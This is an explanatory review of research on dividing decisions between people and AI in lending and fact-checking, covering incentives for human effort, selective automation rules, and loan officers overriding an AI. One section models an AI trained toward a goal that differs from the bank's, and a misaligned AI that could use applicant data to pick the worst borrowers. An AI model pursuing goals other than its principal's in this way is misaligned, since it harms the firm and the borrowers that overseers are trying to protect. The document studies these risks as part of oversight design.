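Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to a perfect AI, a good one that was right about 85% of the time, a weaker one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Each recruiter assessed four applications alone and eight more in a practice round, with feedback after each, before the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua analysed 5,184 decisions after excluding 19 people who failed an attention check. The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without one.

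| AI given to the recruiter | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter | Seconds per application | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| Good | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the good one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed the AI's advice less often. This fits the prediction that a better AI reduces effort, although the other measure of effort, the number of clicks to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly. Researchers have also measured a fall in effort among fact-checkers.

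The evidence that less effort led to worse decisions is much weaker. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence in each answer (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. The weaker AI's advantage came mainly from experienced recruiters, but the paper doesn't test whether the advantage differed between experienced and less experienced recruiters.

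Popular accounts often go further. In a passage from his book quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In fact, recruiters with the good AI did slightly better than those with none. Collins's main objection is that the good AI would have scored 85% by itself. Recruiters brought that down to about 74% by overriding it on the wrong applications, so they may have relied on it too little on this task. The evidence for this is stronger with the perfect AI, because recruiters had read that it was almost always right and still lost about 15 points by overriding it.

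Collins also questions what the recruiters were reacting to. The instructions described the good AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and they mentioned "a few" mistakes for one and "some" for the other. Either this wording or the percentages might have changed the recruiters' behaviour. If the wording did, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it less favourably. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but is more optimistic that the difference in time would remain.

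The experiment also tests only part of the theory. Dell'Acqua's own model, which differs from that of Athey and colleagues, assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, which he notes is a simplification. In the model, accuracy is therefore perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter always makes an effort, and perfect again with a flawless AI, but lower in between. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and they had no private information about candidates that could have made their effort more valuable.

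More importantly, recruiters had the final say in every version of the experiment, so it shows how people in charge respond to a better AI, but not whether being in charge makes them work harder. Direct evidence on that seems scarce. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on designing workplaces around people and found that only 14 had direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

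### Paying for effort instead

In the model, the final say is the bank's only way to motivate the officer. If the bank could see how hard the officer worked, it could instead pay just enough to make extra effort worthwhile. In the worked example with E = 0.6, the bank's profit after these payments rises to 0.779 with the AI in charge but only to 0.760 with the officer in charge, which reverses the earlier ranking. The AI then does better at every level of E above zero, because the bank no longer has to accept the officer's choice of package to get the officer's effort. Leaving the final say with an employee is therefore partly a substitute for pay, and it makes most sense where effort is hard to observe.

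Effort is usually hard to observe, so firms tend to pay for results. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why this gets expensive as AI improves. Suppose an officer reviews files decided by an AI and earns a reward for each correct decision. Effort e catches a share e of the AI's mistakes and costs the officer e²/2. If the AI is wrong on 10% of files, the reward must be 5 for the officer to catch half of the mistakes. If it is wrong on 1%, the reward must be 50, although the effort still costs the officer only 0.125. The reward has to rise because the officer could earn nearly all of it by approving whatever the AI proposed. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem. Random spot checks or bonuses for reaching a target may slow the rise, but the required pay still grows without limit as the AI's errors become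 rarer.

They extend a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises for managers. Given this cost, a firm might reasonably delay adopting a better AI, prefer a less reliable one, or give up on oversight and accept occasional failures. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that employees can focus on the cases where it is likely to fail. This is more practical than making an AI worse at everything.

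As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm deliberately show a wrong recommendation on a small, random share of files and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of files contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the officer in the example again catches half of all mistakes. The bonuses cost 0.25 per file on average, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors keep the officer as alert as an unreliable AI might, without the firm using such an AI for real decisions.

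Planting errors works only if employees can't tell them from real ones and the firm knows the right answer to each planted case. A bank could reuse old loans that the AI scored as safe but that later defaulted. It doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, so it could more easily train officers to catch bad approvals than bad refusals.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for independent decisions. In its model, people may accept the AI's advice even when they would be more accurate themselves, because the improvement is too small to justify the work. The bonus gives them a reason to do that work, but it may also reward them for doing it when the AI was already right. Fear of blame, like pay, can affect how closely an officer checks a file.

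### An AI that wants something else, or fails without warning

The model assumes that the AI chooses what is best for the bank whenever it learns the payoffs, and makes no recommendation whenever it fails. Real AI systems may not do either.

Misalignment strengthens the case for leaving the final say with the officer. Suppose the bank trained its AI to minimise defaults, so that the package it picks earns the bank 0.9 instead of 1, with everything else in the example unchanged. At E = 0.7, the bank now earns about 0.74 with the officer in charge and 0.70 with the AI. The AI should have the final say only when E exceeds 0.86, up from two-thirds. But a slightly misaligned AI can still be worth using if it finds options the officer would miss. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that a capable but misaligned agent can be a better choice than a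 perfectly aligned but less capable one.

These calculations assume that the bank knows how misaligned its AI is. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a decision-maker who does not know this and weighs the best possible outcome against the worst. The decision-maker can limit what the AI sees and fix how many people in each group it must approve, instead of reviewing individual decisions. The paper's main example is medical treatment, but the reasoning also applies to loans.

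In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a cautious lender would use the AI only for groups in which lending roughly breaks even on average. It would approve or refuse everyone in the clearer groups without using the AI. The more weight the lender puts on the best outcome, the more groups it hands over to the AI. In a group where most applicants would default, the lender should let the AI see information that could prove an applicant safe, because an aligned AI needs it to find the few good borrowers. But the lender may want to limit information that could identify applicants who are certain to default, because a misaligned AI could use it to pick the worst ones. Fudenberg and Liang compare leaving decisions to a person with giving the AI no additional information, so their model does not include the employee's effort.

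The argument that a good enough AI should take over is weaker still if the AI can fail without warning. In the original model, the AI should always have the final say once E reaches α. At E = 0.9, the bank earns 0.908 with the AI in charge and 0.845 with the officer in charge. But suppose that in the other 10% of cases the AI confidently picks a damaging package that costs the bank and the officer 5 each. With the AI in charge, the bank's expected profit falls to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40. If the officer has the final say, sharing the loss gives them good reason to investigate every file, and the bank earns 0.80. If silent failures happen in only 1% of cases, the bank again does better with the AI in charge, earning 0.94 rather than 0.86. Whether an accurate AI should have the final say therefore depends on how much its remaining mistakes cost and whether anyone can foresee them.

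*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) focuses on the cost of checking an AI's work for a similar reason. If AI systems can do more work than people can afford to check, the results the firm measures may improve while the real results get worse. The firm would then benefit more from making checking cheaper than from further improving the AI's measured performance.

### Mistaken beliefs and fading skills

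Employees in the Athey model know exactly how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) drops that assumption and also lets workers use the time they save productively. A worker with limited capacity can put more effort into each project or complete more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because the worker spends less time on each project and finishes more of them. The fall in effort that looks harmful in the bakery example may therefore do no harm if the officer uses the time to visit another applicant.

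If workers overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and output can fall as the AI improves. If they underrate it, output still grows, but more slowly. A firm can respond by correcting workers' beliefs or by charging them part of the cost of using the AI. Correcting beliefs is most valuable when workers overrate the AI. When they underrate it, their extra care may suit the firm, which pays for each use of the AI and wants them to put more work into each project than they would otherwise choose. This is theory, and Qi and Wang do not measure how often workers make either mistake.

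The work people do today also affects what they can do later. *The Institutional Window* (2026) studies how many cases people must handle themselves to keep the skill to take over from an AI. In its basic model, people learn only from cases where the AI fails, and their skill fades when they are not engaged. If learning and fading happen at the same underlying rate, people must work on 67% of cases when the AI fails on half of them, and on 91% when it fails on a tenth. By the paper's estimates, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI.

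Such high figures depend on people learning nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also considers that checking a correct answer may teach something. If it teaches half as much as finding a mistake, the 91% in this example falls to 65%. The required share still rises as the AI improves, but it no longer approaches 100%. A firm could meet this need without giving officers the final say on everything, either by reserving some cases for practice or by having officers decide before they see the AI's answer.

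A firm can also adjust the AI's authority as evidence about its performance accumulates. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a rule for doing this continually. Such a rule depends on prompt feedback, so it would probably work better for setting a retailer's prices than for approving a bank's loans.

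## Which cases should the AI decide alone, and which should go to a person?

A firm that uses selective automation lets the AI decide some cases and sends the rest to a person, so it has to choose which cases go where. A person who sees the AI's assessment can be more accurate than the AI alone only if they know something the AI does not and give that knowledge the right weight. A loan officer who has read only the file the AI has read has no such knowledge. An officer who knows about the roadworks outside the bakery gives them too much weight if they let the roadworks excuse every weak figure in its accounts.

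### When the person and the AI share evidence

Both conditions are harder to meet when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues measure the shared evidence with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI's estimate rests on five pieces of evidence and the officer knows four of them, the overlap is 0.8. In their model, the person ignores the overlap and so double counts the shared evidence.

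Suppose an officer is estimating the bakery's future income. The officer has ten equally informative pieces of evidence, which reduce the expected squared error of the estimate from 1 to 0.5. The bank then adds an AI with five pieces of evidence of the same quality. If the officer already knows one of the five, the error falls to 0.43. If the officer already knows four, it rises to 0.53, which is worse than having no AI. An officer who weighed the AI's estimate perfectly would have reached 0.49, so the AI did add a little information, but double counting cost more than that information was worth. The formula behind these figures is:

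expected error = 1/T + 2λA/T²

Here λ (lambda) is the overlap, A is the strength of the AI's evidence, and T is the total strength of the evidence the officer seems to have. Ten pieces of evidence together have a strength of 1, as does what the officer knew at the start, so A is 0.5 and T is 2.5. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

In this model, any AI improves the officer's estimates if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes them worse if the overlap is above one half. With an overlap of 0.6 in this example, the AI helps the officer only if it has more than four pieces of evidence, and it does better alone once it has more than about twelve. With an overlap above 0.75, the officer and the AI together are never the best choice, so the officer should work alone until the AI has more evidence than the officer does, and the AI should then take over.

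When a person and an AI make independent judgments, two weak warnings can add up to a strong one. In a medical example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One warning raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent warnings raise it to 83%. The same arithmetic would apply to an accountant and an AI looking for a rare kind of fraud.

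### Comparing the person and the AI at each score

Few firms could measure overlap directly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, propose a method that doesn't require it. It applies to yes-or-no questions on which the AI gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes. The firm shows people this probability on a range of cases and records how often they are right at each value. They call the result V(x). An AI deciding alone would choose the likelier answer, so it would be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If accuracy is the goal, the rule is:

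automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise send the case to a person

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) in an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| about 0.80 | about 80% | about 79% | AI, narrowly |
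| 0.95 | 95% | less than 95% | AI |

At 0.50 the AI is guessing, and people can do better by looking for evidence. At 0.95 a person could be right 95% of the time by always agreeing with the AI, but people sometimes overrule it and are usually wrong when they do. If people used all the available evidence perfectly, V(x) would never fall below the AI's accuracy. So in this framework, apart from saving time, automation is useful only because people misuse the evidence they have.

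V(x) already includes the effects of private information, bias and reduced effort, so the firm doesn't have to measure them separately. But the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given. For example, they must be equally accurate whether the AI reports 70% or reports that the probability is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. This assumption lets the firm predict the results of arrangements it has never tried.

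For example, suppose half of the cases have a score of 0.24 and half have a score of 0.81. By the paper's estimates, people who see the exact scores would be right on 73% of the first group and 79% of the second, or 76% overall. If they knew only that the average was about 0.53, they would be right about 63% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern across the full range of scores, so the firm should show the AI's exact probability on any case it sends to a person.

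Amin and colleagues point out that the assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, people's judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's once the truth of the statement was taken into account (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). If an officer and an AI read the same accounts, their judgements may be much more strongly correlated, and a bank would then need to test its arrangements directly.

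A bank would also compare losses instead of accuracy. On the bakery's figures, if the risk of default is x, the bank's expected loss is £36,000x when the AI lends and £4,000(1 − x) when it refuses, so the AI alone chooses whichever is smaller. The officer who could tell the 4% risks from the 20% risks saves the bank an average of £1,200 per file.

Even an officer who always knew who would repay could save an average of only £720 per file at a 2% risk of default and £2,000 at 50%, compared with £3,600 at the break-even risk of 10%. The bank should therefore concentrate its reviews around 10%, where the choice between lending and refusing is closest, rather than around 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

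A medical study by Shah and colleagues supports this. It combined an AI's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists. When both kinds of error counted as equally bad, radiologists who added more to the AI's predictions also tended to improve decisions more. But when a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed disease, the radiologists' knowledge rarely mattered. Even in the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the AI disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion would have changed the best decision only 3% of the time.

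### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Unlike the AI, they could also search the web. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20.

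People who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But people did better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when its confidence was high. The best rule was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and send the cases in between to a person.

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) then chose five arrangements to test on new participants. They registered the arrangements and their cut-offs that August, before the second stage began. In September, 2,000 people each judged eight statements under every arrangement.

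| Arrangement | Accuracy expected from stage one | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
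| AI decides everything | 73.3% | – |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than expected. A likely reason is that the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people, which the method's main assumption rules out. The error was too small to change the ranking of the best arrangements.

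Selective automation was 1.6 points better than letting the AI decide everything and 2.6 points better than letting people decide everything. Almost all the benefit came from dividing up the cases. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases that went to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The probability gave people little information about statements the AI was unsure of, and people could add little on the others.

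Even the best statistical formula for combining each person's answer with the AI's probability was right only 75.3% of the time. A firm doing similar work would therefore gain little from collecting people's opinions on every case and letting software combine them, and it would lose the time saved by automating some cases. People who decided everything with the AI's help spent about 45 seconds per statement, compared with an average of about 20 seconds under the best mixed arrangement, counting automated statements as zero.

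### Trusting oneself too much

People in the experiment gave the AI too little influence over their answers, possibly because they distrusted it or because they trusted themselves too much. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used answers given without the AI's help to estimate how good people's own evidence was. They then estimated how much weight people gave to that evidence and to the AI.

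The main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that people called certainly false, 29% were true. Using all the information perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting the weight people gave to their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting the weight they gave to the AI by only 0.1. These figures concern errors in combining information, which explain at least 7.7% of the wrong answers people gave with the AI's help. Many of the other wrong answers probably came from not having enough information.

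Professionals may make a different mistake. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other co-authors found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI and roughly the right weight to their own judgement. Both mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose someone's own evidence gives a 65% chance that a statement is true, and the AI's gives 30%. Suppose also that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and that true and false statements are equally common. The correct way to combine them is to add their log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of "true" divided by the chance of "false"), giving each a weight of 1.

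| Whose weights | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI | Combined chance of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 58% |

Both groups would answer "true" when the evidence favours "false", but the fact-checkers need to learn how often they are wrong, while the radiologists need to learn how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies also differed in the task and in how they measured people's evidence.

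A firm might want to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people follow it more often. The team calculated that a designer who expected people to keep believing the exaggerated figures would predict 74.7% accuracy. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the accuracy achieved with honest probabilities in the first stage.

People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory of effort predicts. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. But the overall effect on the quality of their own evidence was small, so hiding the AI's probability to make people work harder would have done more harm than good.

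### What changes with a better AI

V(x) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer AI's scores without repeating the experiment. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The estimates below come from a sample of 5,000 statements, so the figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from those above.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
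| Accuracy if people decide everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of cases sent to people under the best rule | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from the best rule over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but they would hardly improve the result, because most of those statements have scores close to the cut-offs, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. A firm that had to pay for people's time might reasonably automate everything. Giving people the final say on every statement would now increase the number of errors per 1,000 statements from 136 to 170.

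The estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's. This may overstate how much people would add. In the original experiment, people could search the web and the AI could not, so searching gave them information the AI lacked. Sol can run the same searches, so its evidence overlaps more with theirs. Statements Sol is still unsure about after searching may also be hard for people to check.

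The team examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, Sol was wrong on about 5% of statements rather than 14%, although the check would miss any statements on which Sol and the official answer were both wrong. Faulty official answers also distort the measure of people's accuracy and the calibration of the AI, and therefore the cut-offs. A firm should check a sample of its own records before using them to decide what to automate.

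The experiment tested fact-checking, which is not an economic decision. Both kinds of error counted equally, and participants had no reason to prefer one answer to the other. The results support the method, but a bank or retailer would have to estimate its own cut-offs.

### Simpler signals for loan specialists

Some lenders cannot or will not let an AI decide alone. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether people make better decisions when they get less detail about the AI's prediction. About 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, earning 10 cents for each correct approval or refusal. In different rounds they saw no AI advice, the AI's estimated probability of repayment, or only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

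| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | about 68% |
| The AI's exact probability | about 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| For comparison: approving everyone | 66% |
| For comparison: the AI alone | 82% |

Telling specialists only whether the probability was above 50% also made them about 7% faster than giving them the exact figure. The other two cut-offs did no better than giving no advice, so a simple signal helps only if the cut-off is right. The right cut-off here was 50% because correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus. A bank that breaks even at a 10% risk of default would need to set the cut-off at a 90% chance of repayment.

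Removing information helped because the specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. A specialist inclined to refuse an applicant might ignore a score of 55%. "Above 50%" is a stronger reason to approve because it could also mean 80% or 95%. But it hides the difference between 55% and 95% from someone who could use it.

That drawback did no harm in this experiment, because the AI had access to all the information in the applications and the specialists' judgements didn't improve its predictions. Anything that made the specialists follow the AI more often was likely to improve their decisions. The fact-checkers had information of their own, so exact probabilities could help them decide when to rely on that information. In practice, they did about as well with a three-way signal as with exact probabilities. A simple signal could be a worse choice for a loan officer who has visited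 the applicant, and may know things the AI doesn't, than it was for the specialists.

Even with the best signal, specialists were right 8 percentage points less often than the AI alone. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) studies the theoretical limits of simplifying the information people receive, with lending as one application. Simplifying can sometimes remove all the harm done by people's biases, but that harm is hardest to remove in the decisions where information is most valuable.

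### Learning when to hand over a case

Computer scientists have developed a more detailed way to divide up cases, called learning to defer. They train a system on past cases, the correct answers and a particular person's decisions, and the system learns both to answer and to hand cases over. It hands over a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as its own:

hand over if P(person is right | case) ≥ P(AI is right | case)

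V(x) depends only on the AI's score, but a system that learns to defer can use all the information it has about the case. If a bakery and a garage both have a 12% risk of default, the system could send the bakery's case to an officer who is good at judging bakeries and decide the garage's case itself.

Most such systems treat a person's reliability as fixed, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites evidence that it changes. In a study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system therefore tracks whether the person's recent answers were right, and hands over fewer cases when the person is doing badly. It was more accurate than a standard system in tests on images, X-rays and hate speech, although the people in these tests were simulated. It also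 needs prompt feedback on recent decisions, which lenders rarely get.

Which cases the AI hands over can also change how people decide. Suppose the fact-checking AI automatically accepted every statement it rated above 58% and sent the rest to people without its scores. People who knew this would become more suspicious of the statements they received, and Agarwal and colleagues predict that they would judge 65% of them correctly. The prediction would be 61% if people answered as they did before, so a system designed on that assumption might automate too much.

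Handing over a case can also waste what the AI knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with a task in which the AI and the person each see one of two clues. If there are four equally likely answers and each clue narrows them down to two, either party alone would be right half the time, but together they could always find the answer. The bakery's application is similar if the AI knows about the missed supplier payments and the officer knows about the roadworks. In such cases, the officer needs to see the AI's evidence as well as the file.

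*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) leaves every decision to a person, while the system learns when to show its information. This suits a lender that must leave the final say with its staff, but the lender then cannot bypass an officer who judges a particular kind of case poorly.

### When the rule stops working

All these methods need reliable probabilities. If an AI reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, it will decide cases that should have gone to a person. Shah and colleagues simulated such errors by shifting the AI's estimates by enough to move a 50% estimate to about 73%. In some simulations, their method then recommended human review for about half of the cases in which review was worthless.

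How a firm obtains a probability also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated estimates from the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the words "true" and "false", the model was right on 73.3% of statements. When they asked it to state a probability, it was right on only 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true. A firm can correct poorly calibrated scores if it has enough past cases with known outcomes, but a bank doesn't have these outcomes for the applicants it refused.

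Even a well-calibrated AI can become unreliable when conditions change. In a recession, applicants given a 4% chance of default might default at a rate of 12%. A bank that automatically approves everyone below 5% would keep lending to them at a loss, and no officer would see the applications. Agarwal and colleagues note that a firm can recalibrate the AI when conditions change slowly. A sudden change is harder to handle because borrowers may take months to default.

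People may also have goals other than accuracy. The fact-checkers were paid more for being accurate, but a loan officer with a monthly lending target might approve doubtful loans whatever probability the AI gave. An estimate of V(x) made before the bank introduced the target would then be out of date. If the bank used software to combine officers' opinions with the AI's, officers could exaggerate to get the result they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues leave such systems out of their analysis partly for this reason.

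The supplier of the AI can be strategic too. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a supplier that shares the cost of mistakes with a human decision-maker, who can pay to review a case more closely. The supplier does best by designing its advice around the point at which the person would start reviewing. It may give the same advice on cases that call for opposite decisions if that leads the person to review them. The supplier may want more review than the person does, because the person pays for it.

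Finally, selective automation changes the work that people do. Under the rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, they would see only the 14% of statements that were hardest for the AI. If their skills fade because they never see ordinary cases, V(x) will decrease for the cases the firm sends them. The fact-checking experiment could not have detected this, because participants typically finished the first stage in 44 minutes. A bank that reserves some ordinary applications for practice should choose them at random, so that it can also compare officers' decisions with the AI's and notice sooner if its cut-offs are out of date.

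## When do loan officers improve on the model's recommendation?

Several researchers have studied people who see a model's recommendation when lending real money. Most of the experiments described so far used test questions or simplified files, and the officer who knew about the roadworks is an invented example. In the studies of real lending, officers add most when they learn something the model has no record of, and do worst when they have their own reasons to approve a loan. It is less clear whether they improve on the model on average.

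### A lender that tried three arrangements

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made all its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and officers have had the final say.

The company brought people back for two main reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risks by setting higher rates. Competition had also pushed the company to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more. It hired experienced officers from other lenders instead of rehiring its former staff. The rules, the borrowers and the officers all changed, so comparing profits across the three periods would not show which arrangement was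 best.

Under the current arrangement, a customer officer, whose job is to bring in business, helps the applicant apply. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends against lending. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

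The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had advised refusing 61% of them, and the officers were more generous on every term.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | ¥12,109 (estimated) | ¥13,153 |

### How much profit did the officers add?

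Chen and colleagues compare the profit the company made on each loan with an estimate of what it would have made by following the AI:

officers' contribution (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit under the AI) / amount borrowed

Profit here is the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent. In the paper's example, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000, and the company earned ¥5,933. Since the AI's limit was half the officer's, the calculation assumes that the borrower would have drawn half as much, ¥50,000, on which the company would have earned ¥3,491. The officer's contribution is the difference, ¥2,442, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

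Officers added profit on 57% of loans and reduced it on the rest, according to Chen and colleagues' conference slides. Their average contribution was 0.21% and the median was 0.18%. The standard deviation was about 6 percentage points, so individual gains and losses were often much larger than the average.

The estimate depends partly on what the company would have done with the money for loans the AI advised against. Chen and colleagues assume that it would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. That rate is lower than the one the AI suggested, which reduces the AI's estimated profit and makes the officers look better. The officers' average contribution is so small that a less favourable assumption could erase it.

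Another important assumption is that people borrow in proportion to their limit. In the example, the AI's limit would have covered everything the borrower drew. Had the borrower drawn the full ¥100,000 on the AI's terms, the company would have earned about ¥6,982, and the officer would have cost it ¥1,049 instead of adding ¥2,442. Borrowers with higher limits generally borrow more, so the assumption may be reasonable on average. But it means that lending more counts toward an officer's contribution, and differences in loan size account for more than a third of the variation in that contribution.

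Based on the averages in the table, the AI's terms would have earned about ¥9.50 per ¥100 of credit approved, while the officers' terms earned about ¥8.10. The officers' generosity therefore raised profit only if the company had spare money to lend. If other borrowers were waiting for that money, following the AI might have been more profitable.

### Defaults and missing refusals

The calculation also assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would have defaulted on the AI's. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a conference discussion of the paper, Liu (2026) considers this the study's most troubling assumption. Suppose the bakery could afford the repayments on £20,000 but not on £40,000. If the AI recommended £20,000 and the officer lent £40,000, the officer's decision would have caused the default, but the calculation would assume that the bakery would have defaulted on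 the smaller loan too.

The assumption is even harder to defend for the 61% of loans that the AI advised against. In the calculation, the company lends to someone else instead, but that person has the same repayment record as the borrower the AI would have refused. The calculation therefore leaves out any benefit from avoiding bad borrowers, which is the main purpose of a refusal.

Default in this study means being at least ten days late with a payment, which is an unusually mild definition. It happened on about 16% of the loans. The company nearly always recovers the principal eventually. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may put pressure on borrowers through their relatives and business associates. Generous officers would cost more at a lender that often lost the principal.

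The data contain no refused applications, because privacy rules prevent the company from keeping them. Chen and colleagues reply that officers rarely refuse a loan the AI has approved, so the AI and the officer both refused nearly all the missing applications. Liu accepts this argument for the average result, but not for comparisons between kinds of loan. If officers approve applicants whose families promise to help and refuse those whose families won't, the data will contain mostly the favourable cases.

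Liu suggests counting the applications that the AI approved but officers refused. If these were under 5% of the total, the problem would be small, but 20–30% would call for much more caution. The company could also compare only loans that both the AI and officers approved, and use the AI's risk scores to estimate how the chance of default varies with the terms.

### Soft information, personal ties, targets and fatigue

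Comparisons between loans are more informative than the average because an error that affects all loans equally cancels out. The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed, in percentage points of the amount borrowed, when each circumstance was present. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
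|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26* | +0.48 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15* |
| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
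| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |
| Just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |

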